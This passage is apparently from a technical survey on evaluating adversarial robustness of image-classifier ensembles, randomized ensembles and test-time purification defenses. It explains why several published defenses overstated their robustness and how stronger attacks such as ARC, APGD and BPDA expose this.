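$$x'_j=\arg\min_{z}\big\|f_j^l(z)-f_j^l(x)\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The result still looks like a ship, but member $j$ will tend to call it a dog. Every other member $i$ then learns to call it a ship, by minimizing

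$$\sum_{j\neq i}L_i\big(x'_j,\,y_s\big)$$

where $y_s$ is the label "ship". Member $j$ doesn't train on its own altered image, so it can go on using the pattern. For three members, Yang and colleagues set the training ε to 0.07, about 18/255, which is more than twice the usual attack budget.

*TRS* (2021) also penalizes similar gradients, but adds a smoothness term. For each pair of members, the penalty is

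$$\lambda_a\big|\cos(g_a,g_b)\big|+\lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\Big(\big\|\nabla\ell_a(\hat x)\big\|_2+\big\|\nabla\ell_b(\hat x)\big\|_2\Big)$$

The absolute value favours gradients at right angles over opposite gradients, because opposite gradients would make the members contradict each other. The second term reduces the gradients at the point near the image where they are largest. Without it, right angles at the image mean little, because the gradients can turn sharply a short distance away. For example, two decision boundaries can zigzag along the same path and still be at right angles to each other almost everywhere.

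### What the smoothness bound covers

*TRS* supports this design with a theorem. Suppose the gradients are never longer than $B$ and change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, and no cosine between the two members' gradients exceeds $S$. For a perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most ε, the probability that both members classify the clean image correctly and the altered one wrongly is at most

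$$\frac{\xi_a+\xi_b}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

provided the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_a$ and $\xi_b$ are the members' average losses on clean images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either member gives to any wrong label on any clean image.

The square root comes from the angle between the two members' gradients. Even when the gradients are at right angles, the attacker's best compromise lies halfway between them, at 45° to each, and keeps 1/√2, or about 71%, of the attack's effect on each member.

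When $\xi_a+\xi_b=0.2$, $\ell_{\min}=5$, $\varepsilon B=1$ and $\beta\varepsilon^2=0.5$, the bound is 8.0% with identical gradients and 7.2% with gradients at right angles. Halving $B$ and $\beta$ while keeping the gradients identical lowers it to 5.3%, so in this example smoothness helps more than diversity.

The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found the perturbation, so the bound covers a joint attack on both members as well as a transferred one. But the bound probably never applies to a real network. If either member gives a single image a wrong label with 90% confidence, $\ell_{\min}$ is at most 0.11, and the denominator is negative for all but minute perturbations. The theorem is a reason to try smoothing, but it can't certify a trained ensemble. *TRS* also proves a lower bound, which shows that smooth members with similar gradients must share many adversarial examples.

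### The first attack on ADP

Pang and colleagues reported that ADP raised the accuracy of three small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 from 23.4% to 48.4% under PGD with an ε of 0.01, and from 6.6% to 30.4% with an ε of 0.02. The attack took ten steps of size ε/10.

Those ten steps add up to exactly ε, but a colour value that starts at the wrong edge of the budget has to move 2ε to reach the better edge. From a uniformly random start, half the values can't reach the better edge even if every step goes the right way. Without the random start, the same attack reduced the ordinary ensemble's accuracy at 0.01 further, to 18.5%.

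Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defenses, including ADP, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below its claimed level. They classify ADP's case as a failure to optimize the loss properly, a category that includes using too few iterations. *TRS* also describes ADP as vulnerable to attacks run to convergence.

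Two other groups retrained ADP and attacked it with 50 steps of ε/5 from five random starts, enough to cross the whole budget several times. Yang and colleagues measured 9.3% accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 0.4% at 0.02, while *TRS* measured 9.0% and 0.1%. Yang and colleagues' ordinary ensemble kept 1.1% at 0.01, so ADP's advantage at that budget fell from 25 points to about 8. The weak attack had inflated both ensembles' scores, and comparing them under the same attack didn't correct for this.

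### Transfer attacks and white-box attacks

Yang and colleagues tested ADP, GAL and DVERGE on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For the transfer test, they used separate, normally trained ensembles to make 30 adversarial versions of each image, and required the defense to classify all 30 correctly. The white-box attack was the 50-step PGD described above. The table gives averages over three training runs. An ε of 0.01 is about 2.5/255, and 0.03 is about 8/255.

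| Training, number of members | Clean | Transfer, 0.01 | White-box, 0.01 | Transfer, 0.03 | White-box, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 3 | 93.9% | 9.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP, 3 | 92.8% | 20.9% | 9.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GAL, 3 | 88.3% | 76.6% | 9.3% | 39.8% | 0% |
| DVERGE, 3 | 91.3% | 83.2% | 37.4% | 51.0% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE, 8 | 91.1% | 85.2% | 56.5% | 65.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial, 3 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 69.1% | 73.2% | 48.2% |
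| Adversarial, 8 | 79.4% | 78.2% | 70.9% | 74.9% | 48.9% |

ADP fails even against transfer attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that black-box attacks should fail against ADP if it stopped adversarial examples from transferring. With eight members and an ε of 0.02, ADP's accuracy was 4.9% under the white-box attack but only 0.4% under the transfer attack, which suggests that its gradients still made PGD less effective.

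GAL's measured robustness depends heavily on the attacker. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested it only against transfer attacks. For five ResNet-20 networks at 0.03, they reported 50.0% accuracy under their most successful attack, compared with 8.6% for an ordinary ensemble. Yang and colleagues retrained a five-member GAL ensemble and measured 33.3% in their stricter transfer test. Accuracy fell to 9.2% when the attacker made the examples on other ensembles trained with GAL, and to 0.5% under the white-box attack. The corresponding figures for a five-member DVERGE ensemble are 55.0%, 26.7% and 5.2%. An attacker who knows the training method can therefore remove much of the apparent protection without seeing the weights.

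DVERGE's white-box scores are low but seem to be measured properly. Increasing the number of attack steps from 50 to 500 reduced them by at most 1.2 points at a perturbation size of 0.01. *TRS* measured 37.1% under PGD and 37.6% under a version of APGD, close to the 37.4% Yang and colleagues reported.

*TRS* also tested each part of its own objective on CIFAR-10:

| Training | One step, 0.02 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.02 |
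|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradient similarity alone | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similarity, smoothing only at the image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Penalizing gradient similarity alone protected the ensemble against a single-step attack but gave no protection against an attack that took 50 smaller steps. This is good evidence that the angle between gradients at the original image is the wrong thing to optimize.

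TRS does better than DVERGE under PGD, but some of its gain may come from members that are individually harder to fool, because its smoothness term, like adversarial training, searches the neighbourhood of each image for a bad point. TRS also does far worse than ordinary adversarial training. Under the same PGD settings at 0.02, it kept 15.1% accuracy, while Yang and colleagues' three adversarially trained networks kept 59.2%, though their clean accuracy was only 77.2%.

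In transfer tests at a budget of 0.06, *TRS* reports over 25% for its own method and under 6% for every other ensemble. In Yang and colleagues' test, DVERGE with eight members reached 22.5% at the same budget, so the number of members can matter as much as the method.

### Low transfer and the average

Yang and colleagues also attacked each member of the three-member ensembles separately, with a perturbation budget of 0.03, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other two members. With DVERGE, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another. The rate was 60% to 70% with ADP, and over 80% between two of the three GAL members. Yet the white-box attack at the same budget reduced the DVERGE ensemble's accuracy to 2.2%.

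An attack on the ensemble's average can succeed even when the transfer rate between members is low, because that rate describes perturbations designed for one member. Suppose one network uses only the top half of an image and another uses only the bottom half. An attack designed for either network doesn't affect the other. But the ℓ∞ budget limits each colour value separately, so an attack on the average can alter both halves by the full 8/255 and fool both networks with the same budget it would need for one.

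Real networks aren't divided so neatly, but an image has thousands of colour values, which give a joint attack many ways to combine several perturbations.

### Adding adversarial training

Pang and colleagues reported that ADP also improved adversarial training, raising accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2% under their ten-step PGD at 0.02. The 32.8% baseline was weak, since Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained ensemble kept 59.2% accuracy at the same budget against a much stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses combined with adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone. One cause is that when the attack fails during training, the network doesn't get the adversarial examples it needs to learn from.

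Adding DVERGE to adversarial training gave mixed results. With five members and a perturbation size of 0.03, it raised clean accuracy from 78.6% to 83.4% and transfer accuracy from 73.8% to 76.6%, but reduced white-box accuracy from 48.5% to 42.2%. At 0.01, white-box accuracy rose from 69.6% to 73.2%. Yang and colleagues explain the drop at 0.03 by the members' limited capacity, since the capacity they use to learn diverse fragile patterns isn't available for robust ones.

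With eight members, combining DVERGE with adversarial training reached 85.0% clean accuracy but only 40.8% under the white-box attack, 8 points below adversarial training alone. Part of this loss may come from the training attack. Plain adversarial training attacked the whole ensemble, while the combined version attacked each member separately. Yang and colleagues chose whichever worked better in each case. Adding members also increases the weight of the DVERGE term, which is a sum over the other members.

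*Learning from Peers* (2025) criticizes DVERGE for training each member on its own loss and neglecting attacks on the whole ensemble. It also argues that ADP, GAL and TRS restrict their members by updating them with one shared optimizer. Its method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training, uses an ensemble loss but gives each member a separate optimizer. The paper reports that adversarial examples transfer less between members than with any other method it compares. As with DVERGE, low transfer is not enough to establish that the ensemble is robust, so the paper's tests with PGD and AutoAttack are more relevant.

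*Two is Better than One* (2025) tests ADP, GAL, DVERGE and a fourth objective within the same method for building compact ensembles. For a given architecture, switching objectives changed each reported accuracy by at most 2.3 points, and the scores under attack were mostly around 50%. In Yang and colleagues' tests without adversarial training, ADP and DVERGE differed by 28 points at 0.01. The diversity objective probably matters much less once the members are robust. The 2025 paper's formula for GAL also rewards different predictions, which the 2019 formula doesn't, so evaluators should check which loss the code implements.

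According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), some later methods save time by training with faster but weaker attacks. These methods may have the problem that Tramèr and colleagues describe, so evaluating them requires a stronger attack than the one used in training.

### A protocol

1. Build the transfer matrix. Attack each member alone with at least 50 steps, on images that all members classify correctly, and test the successful examples on every other member. Report every entry, since an average can hide a weak pair. In one five-member DVERGE ensemble, 79% of the second member's adversarial examples fooled the fourth.
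2. Run transfer attacks on the whole ensemble, using surrogates trained normally and surrogates trained with the same defense. Include attacks that seek flat regions of the loss, which produce more transferable examples according to work cited in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026).
3. Attack the averaged prediction with full knowledge of the weights, at 8/255 as well as smaller budgets. Increase the steps to at least 500 and tune the step size. Repeat the attack on the members' raw scores.
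4. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack in steps 2 and 3. If transferred examples succeed where the white-box attack fails, improve the white-box attack.
5. Train one network of equal total size in the same way. Making every layer about $\sqrt N$ times as wide gives roughly the weights and computation of $N$ members, so a single network should be about 1.7 times as wide to match three. As in *Strength in Numbers*, a gain may come from size alone.
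6. Compare the defense with an adversarially trained ensemble of the same size, with similar clean accuracy where possible. Otherwise a method that merely exchanges robustness for clean accuracy can look like an improvement.

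## Attacking ensembles that pick one member at random

The ensembles in the last two sections run every member and combine the outputs. A randomized ensemble runs only one member, drawn afresh for each query, and returns that member's answer. If member $f_i$ has weight $a_i$, the ensemble's accuracy on an altered image is

$$A(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_i\,\mathbf 1\{f_i(x+\delta)=y\}$$

With three equally likely members, a perturbation that fools only one succeeds a third of the time. If the members averaged their outputs instead, it would always succeed or always fail, depending on how confident the fooled member was. A randomized ensemble also needs only one network pass per image. An evaluator can compute $A$ exactly by running each member, so EOT needs no sampling.

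### The argument from game theory

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat robustness as a game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker then picks the best perturbations against it. They prove that for any pair of deterministic choices, one side can improve by changing its choice. A randomized classifier that is right part of the time near the boundary may therefore do better than a deterministic one.

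Their main theorem takes any deterministic classifier $h_1$, finds the best attack on it, and lets $h_2$ be the best classifier against that attack. A mixture that uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise then has a strictly lower risk than $h_1$, provided that

$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1$$

Here $\lambda$ is the attacker's penalty for altering an image. The old attacks now succeed only with probability $\alpha$, because $h_2$ resists them. But $h_2$ makes its own mistakes, which expose images that were safe before. Attacking one of these images succeeds with probability $1-\alpha$ and incurs the penalty $\lambda$, so when $\alpha>1-\lambda$ the penalty exceeds the expected gain.

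Robust accuracy, which benchmarks measure, includes no penalty on the attacker. The theorem doesn't cover it, because the range for $\alpha$ shrinks to nothing as $\lambda$ approaches zero. A mixture can still help without the penalty if the data are favourable. In a toy example by Pinot and colleagues, attacks succeed on 8 points against the original classifier and 7 after adversarial training. Against an even mixture of the two, 2 attacks always succeed and 9 succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5.

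The theorem also assumes that the attacker doesn't randomize. This doesn't weaken the attacker, because the best single perturbation against a known mixture is as good as any random choice of perturbations. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that approximate equilibria always exist when both sides may randomize.

Pinot and colleagues based a method called boosted adversarial training (BAT) on the theorem. It trains one network adversarially, then trains a second network normally on adversarial examples made against the first. The ensemble uses the first network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported 55% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD on the exact average loss, compared with 42% for the first network alone. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 40% and 26%.

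### Where the average gradient leads

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, show that this attack can miss perturbations even when the members are linear. Take an image described by one number, $x=0$, and two equally likely members that give the correct class the scores

$$f_1(x)=1+x,\qquad f_2(x)=1-x$$

At $x=0$ the two losses have equal and opposite gradients, so the average gradient is zero and PGD does not move. But with a budget of 2, an attack can move to $x=2$, where the scores are 3 and −1. A member is wrong when its score is negative, so this halves the accuracy.

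A random start would make PGD work in this example, because at any other point the member closer to its boundary has the larger gradient, and PGD moves toward that boundary. Gradients at right angles are harder to deal with. Suppose the image has two coordinates, the two members' scores are $1-x_1$ and $1-x_2$, and the attacker may move a Euclidean distance of 1.2 from the origin. Moving the full distance along either axis lowers one member's score to −0.2 and halves the accuracy. PGD on the average cross-entropy loss instead moves to the midpoint, (0.85, 0.85), where both scores are still 0.15 and both members are right. The average loss is 0.62 there and 0.56 at the end of either axis, so more steps or restarts only lead back to the midpoint.

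The same thing seems to happen with real networks. On a BAT ensemble, PGD without a random start left 61.10% accuracy. Running PGD from ten random starts and keeping the perturbation with the highest average loss left 62.95%.

### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's remedy, called ARC, works on accuracy directly and uses gradients only to find each member's boundary. Each iteration goes as follows:

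1. Start with an empty step and visit the members in order of weight, largest first.
2. Approximate the current member by a linear function around the current image. Compute the distance to its boundary with every other class, and pick the nearest.
3. Add the direction toward that boundary to the step. If the boundary is within reach, give the new direction enough weight to cross it despite the directions already in the step. Then rescale the step to its fixed length.
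4. Project the altered image back inside the budget and run all the members on it. Keep the new step if the average accuracy does not rise.
5. After the last member, add the step to the perturbation, again only if accuracy does not rise.

Accepting ties lets the attack keep moving while no answer changes. In the right-angle example, ARC first moves 1.2 along the first axis and fools $f_1$. It then tries to cross $f_2$'s boundary as well, which turns the step to about (0.23, 1.18). Now $f_2$ is wrong and $f_1$ is right again, so accuracy is still 50% and ARC keeps the change.

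Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if the members are linear binary classifiers and all classify the original input correctly, ARC finds a perturbation that lowers the ensemble's accuracy whenever an allowed one exists. The proof doesn't show that ARC finds the most harmful perturbation, and it doesn't extend to neural networks.

### Results on published ensembles

The table shows robust accuracy for BAT ensembles of two networks and for the adversarially trained network that each ensemble contains. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others. (The paper abbreviates PGD on the average loss as APGD, which is not the APGD in AutoAttack.)

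| Dataset | Single network, PGD | Single network, ARC | Ensemble, PGD on average loss | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 18.36% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| SVHN | 53.55% | 49.01% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 21.03% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

ARC removes the whole published gain. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the ensembles are more vulnerable than a single network, but they attack the ensembles with ARC and the single network with PGD. When ARC attacks both, three of the ensembles are only 0.9 to 1.7 points worse than a single network, and the SVHN ensemble is 3 points better.

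That last gain can't be real, because the second SVHN network has 0% accuracy under attack. An attacker can fool it on every image and the first network on 51% of them. On each image, the attacker can target whichever vulnerable member has the larger weight, which reduces the ensemble's accuracy to 50% or less for any weights. ARC's 52.01% is therefore too high, and evaluators shouldn't rely on ARC alone.

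Attacking the members separately would also have exposed the CIFAR-10 result without any new method. PGD fools the first network on 54.34% of images, and the ensemble uses that network about 90% of the time. On the remaining images, the attacker can fool the second network. The ensemble's accuracy is then at most

$$1-(0.5434\times0.9+0.4566\times0.1)\approx46.5\%$$

which already reduces a gain of 15 points to less than one.

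ARC's advantage over PGD is larger when no member dominates. Dbouk and Shanbhag built a randomized ensemble from three DVERGE networks, each of which kept about 87% accuracy on perturbations made for the others. At 8/255, PGD on the average loss reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%. A three-member DVERGE ensemble that averaged its outputs kept only 2.2% accuracy under Yang and colleagues' white-box attack. Picking a member at random may therefore preserve some accuracy under attack, but far less than a single adversarially trained network keeps.

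### Masked gradients and random choice together

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, made AutoAttack overestimate robustness using ordinary components. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier and trained only this front end on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch at a learning rate of around one millionth. The front end barely changes the image and is fully differentiable, yet it masks the gradient. They then picked one of three such models at random for each query. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 on 500 images for normally trained ResNet-18 networks.

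| Version | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD but not the gradient-free Square Attack. Picking a member at random stops Square Attack, probably because the attack has to compare scores from different networks, but it doesn't stop PGD. Combining the two defenses stops both attacks, but BPDA still breaks the combination by approximating the front end with the identity function.

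The gap was larger when the underlying classifiers had light adversarial training, at 2/255. The randomized ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks followed by Square Attack, but only 18.2% on adversarial examples transferred from the classifiers without their front ends. AutoAttack's version for randomized models leaves out Square Attack, so its users would not run even that weak check. The accuracy of models with front ends also stayed above zero when the attacker could change every colour value across its whole range, a standard symptom of gradient masking.

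AutoAttack did better on randomized ensembles without the front end. Boytsov and colleagues combined three adversarially trained networks with different architectures. PGD that used one random member for each gradient left accuracy at 64% to 67%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 29% to 47%. The accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly below the members' average accuracy when each was attacked separately with PGD.

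### How much the members can gain

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out exactly when two members are better than one. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their error rates under attack, and let $q$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member but not both with the same perturbation. The ensemble beats its better member if and only if $q>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$. The best weights are then one half each, and the error rate is

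$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-q)$$

If each member fails on 50% of images and $q$ is 10%, the ensemble fails on 45%. Otherwise, the better member alone does at least as well as any mixture.

With two members, unequal weights are never the only best choice. The search for BAT's weights still settled near 90% and 10%, a sign that the attack was missing perturbations. BAT also pairs a fairly robust network with one that fails on every image, so $|\eta_1-\eta_2|$ is large and the condition is very hard to meet.

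For $M$ members sorted by error rate, from lowest to highest, the ensemble's error rate $\eta$ satisfies

$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k}\le\eta\le\eta_M$$

The lower limit is reached only when each perturbation fools just one of the $k$ members in use. The upper limit means that a randomized ensemble is never less robust than its worst member. Averaging the members' outputs does not guarantee this.

An ensemble of eight members that each fail on 38% of images could in theory reach an error rate of 4.75%. In the 2022 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag used Euclidean perturbations to test eight networks of about this quality, each adversarially trained from a different random start. The ensemble gained less than 3 points, because most perturbations that fool one such network also fool others.

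### Whether a deterministic classifier could do as well

For two classes, some deterministic classifier is always at least as robust as a randomized ensemble, even if the ensemble beats each of its members. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomized classifier predicts class 1. A deterministic classifier can instead predict class 1 whenever $h(x)$ is above a threshold $t$. The attacker's best perturbation maximizes $h$ for an image of class 0 and minimizes it for an image of class 1, whether the target is the randomized classifier or a thresholded one. The randomized classifier's error rate under attack is therefore the average of the thresholded classifiers' error rates over all $t$ between 0 and 1, and at least one threshold must do as well as the average.

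With two equally likely members, the deterministic options are to predict class 1 if either member does, or only if both do. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions under which randomizing improves on the original set of classifiers. It also describes the larger deterministic set that contains a matching classifier, both for randomized ensembles and for defenses that add noise to the input or the weights. The existence of this matching classifier is compatible with Pinot and colleagues' theorem, because an attacker who is penalized for each alteration must decide whether to attack at all, and no single decision suits every threshold.

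*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) takes classifiers that add random noise to the input and makes them deterministic by fixing several noise draws in advance. With enough draws, the deterministic classifier's worst-case loss is, with high probability, close to the original's.

With three classes, a randomized classifier can be more robust than any deterministic one. Suppose we have one image from each class, and the attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three. A deterministic classifier must choose one class at each of the three points where two images meet, so at most one image can be classified correctly at both of its meeting points, and robust accuracy is at most 1/3. A classifier that picks between the two possible classes with equal probability is right half the time on every image. At 8/255, such collisions are probably rare in real photographs. *Unveiling the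 Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies discrete data distributions using graph theory and concludes that randomization can play a crucial role when there are more than two classes.

### Robustness for less computation

The main practical reason to use randomized ensembles is now that they need little compute per query. Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed BARRE, which starts with an adversarially trained network and trains each further member on attacks against the whole randomized ensemble. It also optimizes the members' weights. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under ARC at 8/255.

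| Network and ensemble size | Single network | Independently trained members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five members | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, five members | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, four members | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

Most of the gain comes from having several adversarially trained members, and BARRE's special training adds only 0.3 to 1.6 points. These figures depend on an attack by the same researchers, and the SVHN result shows that this attack can miss perturbations.

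With four ResNet-18 members, BARRE was about as robust as MRBoost, which averages the members' outputs and reached 52.15% robust accuracy. BARRE used a quarter of MRBoost's computation but the same memory, and its clean accuracy was 83.54%, compared with 85.07% for MRBoost. BARRE could suit a small device that classifies each input once, but it is a poor choice if the attacker can resubmit an image until the ensemble picks a member that the perturbation fools.

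## Testing defenses that optimize the input or the model at inference

A randomized ensemble runs one network per query. Test-time defenses use far more computation, because they solve a small optimization problem for every image before classifying it. A purifier starts from the input $x$, takes $N$ steps that lower some objective $h$, and classifies the result $z_N$:

$$z_0=x,\qquad z_{i+1}=z_i-\eta\,\nabla h(z_i)$$

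The objective might be a second network's estimate of the probability that someone has tampered with the image. In *model adaptation*, a similar loop leaves the image unchanged and adjusts the weights, the statistics in the normalization layers, or offsets added to the activations. Either way, the defense can adapt to the particular image, which a fixed network can't do.

### How the inner loop obstructs an attack

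By the chain rule, the gradient of the attacker's loss through the whole loop is

$$\nabla_x L=J_0^\top J_1^\top\cdots J_{N-1}^\top\,\nabla_{z_N}L,\qquad J_i=I-\eta\,\nabla^2h(z_i)$$

Over forty steps, a factor of 1.5 per step makes the gradient about 11 million times its original length, while a factor of 0.7 leaves less than a millionth of it.

Many purifiers use PGD as their inner loop. PGD steps along the sign of $\nabla h$, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so every $J_i$ is the identity and the full gradient equals the BPDA gradient with the identity as the backward-pass approximation. This gradient is correct for infinitesimal changes to the image, but it does not capture how the loop responds to larger ones.

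Randomness and slow inference add to the difficulty. If the loop starts from random noise, the attacker has to rerun it for every draw. If the defense is 407 times slower than its base model, attacking a single image with 100 steps and 16 draws per step takes roughly as long as 650,000 gradient computations on the base model.

### The nine re-tested defenses

Croce and colleagues (2022) got around these obstacles for each of nine published defenses. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control). Inference time is relative to the static base model.

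| Defense | What it does at inference | Time | Reported | Re-measured | Static base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE layer | Solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Hedge Defense | Moves the image away from all classes at once | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversaries | Raises confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | Lowers a detector's score for tampering | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
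| Contrastive purification | Makes altered copies of the image agree, using other images for contrast | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects the activations of each layer | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Self-supervised purification | Makes two altered copies get the same output | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | Takes one step toward what a discriminator accepts as clean | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
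| Score-based purification | Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The first five defenses have a robust base model. None of them improves on it, and four score lower. With about 1,000 test images, contrastive purification's 1-point loss could be chance, but AID-purifier's 5.5-point loss probably isn't. A purifier can lower the score because it also moves images that the base model would have classified correctly, and some of them cross a decision boundary.

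AID-purifier seemed to help on SVHN, the house-number dataset, where it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% at 12/255. A longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training reaches more than 40% on this test, so the purifier only improved an unusually weak base model.

The 34.5% robust accuracy for closed-loop control comes from reproducing the original attack; the defense's designers had claimed 50%. An attacker only needs to cause a wrong answer and doesn't have to drive the defense's corrections to zero. The designers had assumed otherwise when they argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible. Croce and colleagues treated the finished corrections as constants and took the gradient through the final forward pass. With this gradient, the same 20-step PGD reduced robust accuracy to 9.5%, and APGD reduced it to 5.6%.

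### A defense that never changes the label

Anti-adversaries run two gradient steps to make the network more confident in the class it already predicts. This doesn't change the prediction, apart from rare rounding effects. The defended and undefended networks therefore have the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy, so any difference in their measured robust accuracy must come from the attack.

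The added confidence flattens the loss. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the gap between the scores has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the correct class's probability. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99999 makes that gradient 10,000 times smaller. The added confidence also hinders Square Attack, which compares scores, so an evaluator who relies on Square Attack to detect gradient masking would miss it here.

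RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced the accuracy of both the defended and the undefended network to 66.6% with 10,000 queries per image. The defense's designers had also run a label-only attack and measured 86.0% for both networks. That is close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%, which suggests that their attack was set up wrongly or stopped too early. Even 66.6% overestimates the robustness of both networks, because adversarial examples transferred from the base model reduced their accuracy to 63.7%.

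### Attacks that return the clean image

The neural ODE defense was tested with AutoAttack, both directly and by transfer from its base model, a network trained with TRADES. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the model already misclassifies it or if the attack fails. A TRADES network of this kind correctly classifies about 85% of clean images and 53% of attacked ones, so AutoAttack alters only about three images in ten, and most of the images the defense receives in the transfer test are clean.

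AutoAttack also stops as soon as an image is misclassified, so many of its adversarial examples lie just past the decision boundary, where a small shift can undo them. Croce and colleagues instead ran 100 iterations of APGD with each of several losses and kept the highest-loss version of every image, whether or not it was misclassified. The defense's accuracy was 60.9% on the transferred AutoAttack images and 52.2% on the high-loss images, below the base model's 53.9%.

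The same mistake affected the evaluation of Hedge Defense. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) bases this defense on the observation that small perturbations can undo adversarial examples. In its tests on a normally trained network, DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, left 0.83% accuracy, but adding random noise to the attacked images brought accuracy back to 74.57%. Accuracy on images from PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, stayed at zero when noise was added.

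Wu and colleagues reported that Hedge Defense raised a leading model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%. They generated all the adversarial examples without the defense in place because they held that "defenses should never interfere with the attacking stage". They were right that running the defense during a standard attack can weaken the attack, but a white-box attacker can adapt the attack to the defense.

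Croce and colleagues built perturbations on a shortened Hedge Defense with 5 inner steps, averaging 4 draws per step, and tested them on the full 20-step defense. With the base model in the table, the full defense had 65.9% robust accuracy on examples made on the base model alone, an apparent gain of 2.9 points, but 61.1% on examples made on the shortened defense. On two other base models, the defended and static figures were within 0.2 points of each other.

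### Gradients from the intermediate images

Self-supervised purification tries eleven sizes of correction, takes five PGD steps for each, and keeps the result with the lowest objective value. Its published accuracy of 51.02% was measured on FGSM examples transferred from the base model. FGSM, a one-step attack, was often stronger than PGD in the same evaluation, which is a common sign of gradient masking.

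BPDA with the identity uses only the gradient at the final purified image. With a long loop, that image can be far from the input, and a small change to the input may send the loop somewhere else. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at the images $z_i$ along the way:

$$g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_zL\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=z_i}$$

The idea is to make every image on the path look like the wrong class, so that the result depends less on where the loop ends. After 1,000 iterations of APGD with this gradient, accuracy was 3.7%. The paper doesn't report a score for the ordinary identity version, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the averaging and how much from using a longer, direct attack.

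### An approximation where none was needed

Score-based purification adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the image and removes it in ten steps with a generative model. It runs this process ten times and averages the class probabilities. Its designers attacked it with EOT and BPDA, replacing the whole purification with the identity on the backward pass. But each step is an ordinary network pass with no rounding or sign function, so the attacker can differentiate through all ten steps instead.

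Ten steps of APGD with 200 draws per step reduced accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%, using gradients that were exact apart from a minor step-size calculation. Ten steps is very few, and earlier results on dividing a budget like this attack's 2,000 gradient computations per image suggest trying more steps with fewer draws, so the true figure may be well below 33.7%. Still, the base model has 0% robust accuracy, so this is the only one of the nine defenses that added much robustness under the new attacks. Diffusion purifiers use the same idea with longer chains.

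### An order for the tests

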